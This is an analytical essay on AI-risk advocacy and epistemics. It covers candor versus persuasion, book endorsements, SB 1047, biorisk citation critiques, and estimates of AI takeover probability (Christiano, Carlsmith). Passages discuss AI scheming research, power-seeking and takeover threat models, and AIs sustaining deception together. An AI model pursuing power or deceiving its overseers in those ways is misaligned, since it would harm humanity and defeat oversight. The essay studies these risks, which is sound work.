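If most people in a room are worried, but each judges what is safe to say by listening to the others, they all hear silence, mistake it for calm and keep quiet. The first person to speak gives the others evidence that they aren't alone in worrying, and makes it easier for the next person to speak. Leahy and Alfour tell people who feel trapped by the Overton window, the range of opinions considered respectable, that their own choices about what to say help set that range.

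Soares describes a dinner in late 2024 at which he encouraged the guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest answer was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official already had a much bigger worry, which the guests had held back. The official said that AI might improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

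A commenter on *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* who had talked to people in AI policy for a grant evaluation described how such a silence sustains itself. The commenter believed that many of them feared an AI takeover most but talked about bioweapons because officials would take that more seriously. They also worried about newcomers "poisoning the well". If an amateur presents a proposal badly, congressional staff laugh about it over drinks, and six months later a better-prepared group with a similar proposal has to overcome the association. That fear seems reasonable, and it gives established advocates a reason to pressure newcomers to be equally cautious in what they say. The commenter had also heard second-hand of somebody in Washington who lost standing by admitting to worries about superintelligence, and conceded that the insiders might be right about the risk of speaking openly.

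The argument works only if most officials are privately worried. If most are not, the first person to speak up looks odd. Soares's account of a dinner shows that one official was worried, and Soares says he isn't free to share everything from such evenings.

### What the book endorsements show

Soares can't publish private conversations, so he relies mainly on the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He treats the praise as evidence that blunt speech works because they didn't soften their claims in the book.

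The authors approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Most people with a slight connection to the authors also gave solid endorsements, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Famous strangers rarely answered. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would yet do so in public.

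Seven people is a small sample. If only half of all national security professionals would have praised the book, a random group of seven would still include five or more who praised it about 23 percent of the time. These seven weren't random, because the authors chose whom to ask. There is no total for the acquaintances of acquaintances, because the authors' table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

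The refusals are a bigger problem for Soares. People who work in AI are the best placed to judge the book's technical claims, and most of them said nothing. Some were no doubt worried about their employers, so their silence can't be counted for or against the book. The politicians' behavior is mixed evidence for his argument. Private praise from members of Congress suggests that some people are indeed hiding their worries, but the members' refusal to go public suggests that speaking openly was still risky.

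Praise for the book also doesn't always mean agreement with it. Among the endorsements Soares reprints, the qualified one comes from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Shanahan was skeptical that the current path leads to extinction, but thought the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote only that the authors raise an incredibly serious issue. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, went much further and called the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity.

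The LessWrong curator who selected the essay for wider attention found its argument only moderately convincing, because so much depended on how the authors had sampled the endorsements. Soares argued elsewhere in the comments that the endorsements would be surprising even if he had picked only the best, since endorsements that good usually can't be found. He has a point. When a former chairman of the Federal Reserve endorses a book like this, the opinion is no longer disreputable. But nobody sent a milder manuscript to a similar group of people, so the endorsements don't show that bluntness won the endorsers over. They also came before publication, so they don't show how ordinary readers would react.

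The essay is also an advertisement for the book. Soares asks readers to help it "cause a big splash", explains that pre-orders could put it on the best-seller lists, and admits that he risks pandering. He therefore had an incentive to present the response as favorably as he honestly could. To his credit, he made the request openly and reported the refusals, which lets readers discount his conclusion accordingly.

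### The dispute over SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill on AI safety. In Soares's summary, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Some of his friends helped draft it, and he advised making it much more explicit about extinction and the need for strong regulation to prevent it. The first drafts had only "the faintest of teeth", he writes, and the legislature soon removed them, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in 2024.

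One of the drafters took this as proof that Soares's advice had been wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares thought the mistake had been caution. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set America behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the established companies. Both seemed to think they were dealing with an ordinary young industry. Soares found this understandable, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for annual reports.

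Soares admits that the defeat couldn't settle the argument. An event favors one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. Suppose the drafter's theory and Soares's theory both gave the actual bill a 60 percent chance of failing. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so an undecided observer should stay undecided. Learning more would require putting a weaker bill and a blunter bill before the same legislature and governor in the same year.

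The drafter and Soares also judged the bill by different standards. The drafter wanted to get a law passed, whereas Soares recalls saying that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. He warns that this memory could be hindsight bias. He suspects that the real bill did harm by implying that annual reports were an adequate answer to the danger. Both could be right, since a weaker bill might have passed and politicians might have learned more from the failure of a blunter one.

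A critic in the comments asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against this one surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had no strong opinion on whether a stronger bill would have been more likely to pass.

The drafter later said that the book endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would tolerate, but added that success in 2025 doesn't prove that courage would have worked in 2023. Another commenter, who had struggled to keep the words "extinction" and even "AGI" in a report written mostly in 2023, agreed that the mood had changed since. They gave most of the credit to "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which would be an impressive success for a mixed essay. The critic instead credited the growing abilities of AI systems. Soares answered that congressional staff were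 already receptive in the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates had done much of the persuading since then. All of these causes operated at once, and anecdotes can't show how much each contributed.

*Why we should talk specifically amid uncertainty* (January 2026) links to Soares's essay but recommends a different kind of courage. It describes a talk at an effective altruism conference in New York, where a longtime Department of War staffer said that policies are always imperfect compromises, and that people who fear criticism avoid proposing any or qualify them until they mean nothing. The post urges advocates to publish specific proposals, accept that the first versions will be wrong and unpopular, and revise them. By that standard the drafters of SB 1047, whom Soares considers timid, were brave because they wrote an actual bill and bargained over it. The post proposes a version of the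 Green New Deal that expands the electricity grid alongside data centers, though its writer concedes that recent versions of the Green New Deal have been vague resolutions rather than bills.

### Objections from people who also worry

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed with Soares that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed of their views. But he thought it was generally a mistake to act as if a claim were obvious when the audience finds it contentious, because listeners wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots and feel less free to ask why they should believe the claim. Shlegeris tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take people's things.

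Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find a claim obvious. He was complaining about people who argue among themselves over whether the risk is 25 percent or more than 90 percent, and then carry that uncertainty into meetings with officials. They forget to mention that companies are recklessly trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, which both sides accept. A skeptic thought the number of AI safety people working for AI companies was a much bigger obstacle.

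The two sides may have less in common than Soares assumes. A commenter who spoke for the 25 percent view said they couldn't honestly announce that the race is ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it would make matters much worse. They compared such an announcement to Iranian leftists' confident demands for an end to the Shah's regime, when so much depended on how it ended. Someone with this opinion who spoke with full candor would give a long, qualified answer, which Soares might well mistake for timidity. The commenter still resolved to say more consistently that they wished people wouldn't race.

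Soares also suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. One reader warned that this looks suspicious unless the speaker can also explain the danger. Soares's question is an appeal to deference. If an expert's conclusion is information, it is fair to report that many experts are worried, but not to use their worry to shut down a question. Soares says in the comments that he wants everyone to think the arguments through for themselves, which doesn't fit well with his advice.

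The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted to take candor further, arguing that people who believe AI developers are endangering everyone's children should have the courage to call them evil. The discussion soon turned to Adolf Eichmann, and an alignment researcher at OpenAI wrote that Nazi comparisons gave him no motivation to engage with the people making them. Soares, who was moderating, ruled it relevant to ask whether people who think the word "evil" is accurate are cowardly to avoid it. But he tried to steer people away from debating whether employees of AI companies are in fact evil, so even he was prepared to discourage sincere opinions that would wreck a discussion.

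### Reticence among climate scientists

Climate science offers better evidence, because people can compare old forecasts with what happened. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, James Hansen (2007) recalls a lawyer challenging him in court to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise more than a meter this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't name one on the spot, though he had sensed deep concern among the relevant scientists in private. He also recalls a conference in the late 1980s where participants told a journalist that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming was probably there. It bothered them that Hansen had told Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves.

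Hansen's candid statements included a guess that melting ice sheets would add 1 centimeter to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount added would double each decade after that. Over nine decades that comes to 2⁹ − 1 = 511 centimeters, or about 5 meters by 2095. He wrote that he couldn't prove the doubling time was right. His readers could at least see which assumption produced the alarming number, while "AGI Ruin" doesn't let readers trace its near-certainty in this way.

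In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed studies that checked the projections of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The projections were more often too low than too high. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists, whose profession values restraint, demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones.

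Fear of ridicule also pushes scientists to hold back what they believe. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Unexpectedly warm weather prevented it, and the conservative press accused them of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release until it had a complete story to tell.

Brysse and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis. They had only a handful of studies, some with overlapping data, and the IPCC's first report had overestimated both warming and sea level rise. They suspect that the bias is stronger in large groups writing a joint assessment than in individual scientists, so the closest parallel in AI would be an official report or a company's public statement. But LessWrong's members voted two of Yudkowsky's bleakest essays the best of 2022, so they are unlikely to punish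 a writer for too much drama, and an author there could easily overstate the danger.

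## The case for keeping research argument apart from persuasion

People who want to separate research argument from persuasion can accept most of what Soares says about candor. They object to documents that report how AI systems behave and also try to get readers to act, because the writer's wish to persuade affects what the document includes and how far readers can rely on it.

### Conclusions that come first

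Yudkowsky, who later wrote "AGI Ruin", made an early version of this complaint in *The Bottom Line* (2007). He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Various signs give imperfect clues, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. The owner of box B hires a "clever arguer", who writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favor B and leaves out those that favor A. Everything on the sheet may be true, but the arguer would have written the same last line wherever the diamond was. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first, then writes down an 85 percent chance that box B contains the diamond, a number that would have been different if the signs had been different.

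A buyer who forgets that the arguer selected the evidence can badly overestimate the odds. Suppose there are ten independent signs, each of which points to the right box 60 percent of the time, and the arguer shows the buyer four that point to B. Taken at face value, these four signs multiply the odds on B by 1.5⁴, or about 5. But the arguer will find at least four signs in B's favor 95 percent of the time if B has the diamond, and 62 percent of the time if it doesn't. A buyer who knows this should multiply the odds by only 0.95/0.62, or about 1.5.

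Similarly, readers of a list of 43 reasons to expect ruin don't know how many opposing considerations the writer left out, and a writer who wants to alarm them has a motive to leave some out.

Researchers can misread evidence without being dishonest. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers who had raised chimps like children wrote down the most impressive signs they saw. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimp, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes, but he also documented every interaction. When he studied the videos, he found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, fear that researchers who are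 sincerely worried about AI could over-interpret its behavior in the same way. Terrace's work shows that a hopeful researcher can catch this error by keeping a complete record, though it isn't evidence of how often the error happens in AI research.

Yudkowsky ends *The Bottom Line* by warning readers to apply the parable to their own thinking, and not to use it as an excuse to dismiss conclusions they dislike. A clever arguer's conclusion may still be true. *Against the Bottom Line* argues that people reach every conclusion by some procedure, so the question is how good that procedure was. Yudkowsky can defend his in part by pointing out that he didn't start with the conclusion he now holds. He founded his institute in 2000 to bring superintelligence about sooner, and turned to its dangers later. But a belief that someone reached honestly twenty years ago can still determine which evidence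 they mention today.

### Methods that work for either side

Opponents can use persuasion too. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Scott Alexander calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right. Stories, emotional appeals and violence are symmetric. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos. If both hire good filmmakers, Alexander expects the films to be equally convincing whatever the facts are, so people who rely on symmetric weapons should expect to win about half the time, by luck.

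A contest of rhetoric favors AI companies over their critics, because the companies can spend far more on advertising and lobbying. People who fear AI may therefore win less than half the time.

Alexander says a debate has a chance of being productive only if two people choose to take part, respect each other, stick to an agreed subject and have no audience cheering them on. An essay on LessWrong, where readers vote on posts, meets few of these conditions, although an exchange in the comments sometimes meets more. Alexander also recommends adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate the question together. In one example, two teams disagreed over whether correcting people's false beliefs strengthens those beliefs. They designed a larger study together, checked the results independently, and found that in most cases it didn't.

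Alexander admits that debate is slow and works only on people who are willing to listen. He also thinks people should use symmetric weapons when the other side does, as long as they don't mistake them for a lasting solution. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years may not care about lasting solutions, which is probably why many of his admirers still write manifestos. In the later essay *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), he worries that reasoning can favor the wrong side, for instance when a useful tradition loses to a neat argument because nobody can say why the tradition works. An experienced engineer with a well-founded hunch about an AI system could lose a debate in the same way.

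Bad arguments can also fail as persuasion. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes people who come away from outreach confused but believing the conclusion. The failure may not show until they meet machine-learning researchers, who know the common objections.

### Statements that hold a group together

People sometimes settle how a group will behave by saying something that sounds like a report. Anna Salamon, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, calls this "narrative syncing". *Narrative Syncing* (2022) includes the example "We don't shout around here", which a newcomer could take as an observation or a rule.

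Salamon ran into this problem at a program on AI risk for computer scientists. Some participants asked which careers would help. When she answered truthfully that she wasn't sure and that they should form their own view of the risk, they became frustrated. When she told them to study machine learning and apply to safety organizations, they were satisfied, but she felt "vaguely dirty". She later concluded that they had been asking which careers would get them accepted as members of the community.

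Salamon sees nothing wrong with setting rules for a group, but she thinks disguising a rule as information does harm. Listeners change their beliefs about the world in response to an attempt to set a rule, and those who disagree feel pressure to keep quiet. She suggests checking whether people feel pressure not to disagree with a sentence. For example, "AI will kill us all" may be a forecast the speaker would bet on or something the speaker says to fit in.

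One commenter thought the ambiguity was rare and didn't matter much. A beginner who asks members of a go club how to improve will get much the same advice whether the goal is to win games or to fit in. But go players can find out whose advice works by playing, and nobody gets that kind of feedback on a forecast of extinction. The pressure to agree on LessWrong can't be overwhelming, since members voted Christiano's long list of disagreements the third-best post of 2022. But Christiano was already a leading researcher, and a newcomer might find it harder to dissent.

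### LessWrong's own guideline

LessWrong's moderators already ask for something like this separation. In their guidelines, they ask users to aim to explain, not persuade, and they look for the same quality when choosing posts for the front page. Writers may still be confident and reach alarming conclusions, as long as they give readers what they need to check those conclusions, including where the argument might be wrong.

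Much of "AGI Ruin" keeps research argument apart from persuasion. Yudkowsky argues point 27, on training an AI against a detector of unaligned thoughts, clearly enough that a reader who disagrees can tell which step to dispute. He also admits how little evidence he has for point 16, on whether an AI will pursue the goal it was trained on. He doesn't ask anyone to donate or sign anything.

Other parts fit the guideline badly. Yudkowsky chose a list because readers wanted their own objections answered first, which is a persuader's reason. His remarks about critics' biases and about who is qualified to correct him don't help anyone find a mistake. Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky is more confident than his arguments justify. On the whole, Yudkowsky is explaining when he makes the technical points in the middle of the list, but mostly pressing for agreement when he discusses other researchers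 at the end.

### An experiment without a control group

When researchers are known to serve a cause, outsiders have reason to discount their findings. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics' former attitude to alignment with suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". People this suspicious will discount sound and unsound work alike unless somebody checks which is which.

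"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models", a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that many people in AI governance had praised, warned that some future models may be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify, partly because they could help people make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) followed up all of the paper's citations on biological risk that could be found. 1a3orn asked whether models give attackers information that they couldn't get from the internet and textbooks, and whether lack of knowledge is what stops attackers.

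Some of the citations were only background. Others led to Anthropic, which reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models but didn't publish the data. In the most frequently cited experiment, students without graduate training in science tried to find out from chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible viruses and explained how someone might obtain them. But no group of students attempted the task with a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show that the chatbots made any difference. A follow-up study, in which people with some biology training questioned a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its safeguards, also lacked this comparison.

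1a3orn then pointed out that the charity Open Philanthropy had funded much of this chain of citations, with grants ranging from $77,000 for one author to at least $5 million for the Centre. The funder may have sincerely wanted to know the answer and the researchers forgot the control group, or it may have wanted, and got, work that passed as science well enough to be footnoted in a policy paper.

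One of the follow-up study's authors replied in the comments that the team had discussed including a search-only group and decided against it. The author conceded that this comparison would have made the study much more rigorous, and that without it the study didn't show that current open models raised the risk from non-experts. The author still expected future models to raise it, because a capable model is like a cheap personal tutor. The author also granted that the team could perhaps have made the same claims without the experiment, but thought policymakers would have found the point less clear. This supports 1a3orn's case better than the list of grants does, because it means the experiment was partly meant to illustrate the point for policymakers.

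*Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* states that the modified model could guide a user in 30 minutes if the user could recognize and ignore its mistakes. One reader objected that such a user would already have to know the answer.

Other commenters thought 1a3orn had exaggerated. The Centre's paper did not recommend banning existing open models, and a footnote made clear that it did not consider them too risky already. Someone who had worked for a year and a half at another organization funded by Open Philanthropy could remember only one project that the funder had initiated. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Oxford institute behind a paper 1a3orn cited approvingly, which argued that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to making such weapons. None of this rules out bias, since people who already share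 a worry will tend to choose similar studies without being told to.

1a3orn's post also mixes research argument with persuasion. Readers can check its account of the citations by opening the papers, but a list of grants doesn't show what a funder secretly wanted. The word "propaganda" in the title invited a quarrel about motives.

*Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* mentions that RAND and Gryphon Scientific were writing up a comparison between teams with internet search and teams that also had a language model, which would provide better evidence. In January 2024, RAND reported that it had found no statistically significant difference between the teams' plans. RAND had also received money from Open Philanthropy, so that funding didn't guarantee an alarming result. But the study tested models from 2023, so it provides little evidence about the far more capable models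 of 2026.

An essay can argue for a policy and still show how it reached its estimates. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. Its author puts COVID's death toll at 30 million and the added chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Since 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, the estimate must also depend on a higher probability or on deadlier pandemics. A skeptic can see this gap because the figures are stated, and can ask about it.

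### The community seen from outside

The second critique concerns the field as a whole. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and extinction risk have merged into one community, where recruitment and research reinforce each other. They base this on a study of four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the recommended books, takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading research on the community's forums. By then, much of what the student reads about AI risk comes from people who already believe the risk is real.

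They also emphasize money, especially the fund that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Other donors remained. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) concludes that the AI safety community is more divided than outsiders may think. The interviewer asked 17 experts how they expected AI to develop and what could go wrong. Many considered a takeover by misaligned AI the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. However, the sample is small, and experts can disagree about strategy while sharing assumptions that none of them examines.

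The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Like alignment researchers, cancer researchers train together, depend on the same funders and marry one another. But other laboratories repeat cancer trials, and alignment research seems to have little independent checking of this kind. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie was the only person to code the papers, and with so few of them, the true share of alignment papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie also didn't compare them with other AI research, which may do no better. Still, the ten papers suggest that alignment researchers are more willing to state their doubts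 than to check one another's results.

### Schneider's bind and Pielke's four roles

Climate scientists had this argument decades earlier. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists face a "double ethical bind". He said they owe the public the whole truth with all its caveats, but they also want to prevent a disaster, which requires getting press coverage by offering "scary scenarios" and saying little about their doubts. Schneider thought no formula could resolve this, and that each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

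Critics quoted the interview for years, often without that last remark, as proof that climate scientists exaggerate. Schneider's candor about the temptation to persuade became a reason to distrust his colleagues. Yudkowsky took a similar risk when he explained how he had chosen the example of burning GPUs.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished four roles for scientists in politics. He illustrated them with the example of a visitor who asks where to eat. The AI examples in the right-hand column are invented.

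| Role | What the visitor gets | What a senator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Facts about nutrition | Papers on how models work |
| Science arbiter | Answers to factual questions, such as which places are open | An answer on whether a model helped novices in a trial |
| Issue advocate | Reasons to choose one restaurant | Reasons to ban the release of powerful models |
| Honest broker | A guide to all the restaurants | The options from no rules to a full ban, with the likely effects of each |

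Pielke considers all four roles legitimate, but which one is useful depends on the dispute. If a tornado is approaching, people agree on what they want and need only the facts. In a dispute over abortion, more facts won't produce agreement because people's values differ. Yudkowsky writes as if AI were like the tornado, and he would be right if extinction were certain, since almost everyone wants to survive. But experts dispute the forecast, and people differ over how much progress they would give up to reduce a risk of 5 or 10 percent, so a senator has more use for a broker than for another advocate.

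### Advocacy as a separate job

Some people accept the separation but think AI safety has far too few advocates. In *Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything*, Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of PauseAI, describes people who were afraid of sinning "by even trying to talk persuasively". They got this fear from Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*, which praises the scout, who wants an accurate map, over the soldier, who defends a position. Elmore replies that an army needs scouts to draw up a good battle plan, but the plan is worthless without soldiers to fight.

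Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, made a similar case in a 2025 series that includes the post "We're Not Advertising Enough". He estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. His group needed money and he began the series by asking for donations, so he had an interest in this conclusion. Few essayists know how to build a broad coalition that can turn people's fear and anger into political action, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also complains that a technical community sounded the alarm before it had built one.

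In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy would be its first priority, communications its second and research its third. Later that year it said its communications were meant to persuade governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Anyone who reads these statements can see that MIRI's public writing is not neutral analysis. But MIRI has not fully separated research from persuasion. Readers take it seriously largely because of its years as a research organization, and Yudkowsky and Soares still make both the technical case and the appeal for a shutdown.

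Those who want less persuasion and those who want more can agree that researchers shouldn't have to be campaigners and that advocates should identify themselves as advocates. Both groups need research that outsiders trust, since a campaign based on unreliable research may pursue the wrong goals.

In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, Elmore tells Miles, a video maker, that she wants people to have accurate ideas but isn't very concerned if they come away with a picture of AI that is biased toward danger. An advocate can get only so much across, and she puts the warning first. That is reasonable for a warning, but it is selective by the standard of "The Bottom Line", and a voter deciding whether to give up the benefits of AI needs to know about them.

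They also disagree about whether the research is finished. Elmore is confident enough in the case for a pause to recruit advocates for it. Others who fear AI think a badly designed pause could raise the risk, and they would rather keep researching.

### Advocacy in a neutral tone

Separation helps only if readers can tell research from advocacy, and many judge by tone. Pielke warned about "stealth issue advocacy", in which a scientist claims to be reporting the science while using it to promote a policy. 1a3orn noted that the paper on open models looked serious and impartial, with good typography and abstract art at the front. Readers who are wary of a self-described rant may be less wary of a document like that.

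A company's review process can make its published research misleading as a whole, even if each paper is accurate and calmly written. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers grew reluctant to start projects they might not be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

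In the auction, a buyer who knows that the arguer works for box B multiplies the odds by about 1.5, while a buyer who mistakes the same sheet for an impartial inventory multiplies them by 5. Yudkowsky's readers can discount his list because they know within a few lines what he wants them to believe, but readers of a company's research have no such warning.

Formal papers are easier to check than most essays. 1a3orn could find the missing control group because the policy paper cited its sources and the experimenters described their method, whereas Yudkowsky's claim that the field is making no progress gives a skeptic nothing specific to check. But readers can't check a study that researchers never began because they expected the communications staff to block it.

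## What a stated probability of catastrophe tells a reader

In 2023 Paul Christiano published his estimates of the probability of bad outcomes from AI. People had misinterpreted a few numbers he quoted on a podcast, so he gave separate figures for outcomes that are often lumped together as "doom".

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from later systems that AIs build |
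| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labor obsolete, so the ten years begin when somebody builds it. By Christiano's figures, most people would survive in half of all AI takeovers, because he thinks AI systems might care about humans a little. He asks readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and says he might give 33, 50 or 66 percent for the same thing on different days.

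Other writers have applied Christiano's numbers to events he was not estimating. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents a list from Wikipedia, which gives his figure as 50 percent, as estimates of human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes his 46 percent in a list that follows an average estimate for extinction, though it warns that definitions of doom vary. His closest estimate to one of extinction was a 20 percent chance that most people die, which includes deaths in wars that no AI started. A reader of either list could conclude that he thinks extinction is more than twice as likely as he does.

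The conditions attached to a probability matter as much as the definitions behind it. Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, taking into account the efforts people will make to prevent one. A commenter put the risk above 95 percent if governments fail to act effectively. Christiano replied that his 15 percent estimate for a takeover by systems that humans build would rise to about 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid one. Much of the apparent gap between them came from this difference in conditions, though he thought the remaining difference between 50 and 95 percent was a real disagreement. He also doubted that "no effort" has a clear meaning, since companies want their products to behave.

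News reports often drop or add conditions. The Tom's Hardware headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives Evan Hubinger's estimate with no condition, while Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds "without proper safeguards". If Hubinger meant that condition, his overall estimate should be lower, because companies might adopt proper safeguards. Quoting the original words lets readers see which event an estimate covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent in an argument about avoiding extinction, but it quotes his prediction that something might go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which is a broader event than extinction.

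### An estimate in six steps

Even when a probability is well defined, readers can't tell from it why the author believes it. "AGI Ruin" concludes that catastrophe is nearly certain without calculating a probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

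| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
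| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514, which Carlsmith rounds to 5 percent. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent, but gave no new figures for the individual premises. Raising premise 3 from 40 to 80 percent would double the total. So would raising all six by about an eighth, although premise 6, already at 95 percent, can't rise that far. A reader can't tell from the new total alone which premises he revised, or by how much.

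The breakdown helped reviewers say where they disagreed. One reviewer, whose views date from mid-2021, objected mainly to the last two premises, thinking that people would find it easier to correct misbehaving systems than Carlsmith assumed. The reviewer concluded that doom would require either many AIs to keep up a deception together for a long time or one AI to improve extremely suddenly, and wanted researchers to investigate how likely those were. Nobody could have derived such a specific proposal from the 5 percent figure alone.

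*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who had given Carlsmith comments on earlier versions, put the same risk at 0.4 percent. That is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's original figure, but lowering each of the six probabilities by about a third is enough to produce it. This shows how moderate disagreements at every step can lead to totals that look irreconcilable. Garfinkel still thought the risk justified major efforts to understand and reduce it, so he was closer to Carlsmith about what to do than about the number.

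### What multiplication can get wrong

Yudkowsky uses the term "Multiple Stage Fallacy" for one danger of estimating a forecast's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Many people hesitate to put any uncertain claim above 90 percent. Someone who never goes above 90 percent for any step can't give a six-step argument more than about 53 percent, or a ten-step argument more than about 35 percent, however good it is. An opponent could make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

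People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the time premise 5 matters, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world the warnings have probably failed, companies have taken serious risks and governments haven't stopped them. Someone who judges premise 5 by today's conditions will set its probability too low. The product of the premises' probabilities is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance if researchers build a dangerous system out of curiosity and without strong incentives.

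Carlsmith raises all three problems himself. As a partial check, he condensed the argument to three premises at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which gives 4.6 percent, and restated it in terms of humanity surviving. The agreement with his six-premise estimate is weak evidence, as he says, because he already knew that estimate. His better reply is that a single overall guess can hide that several things have to go wrong. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

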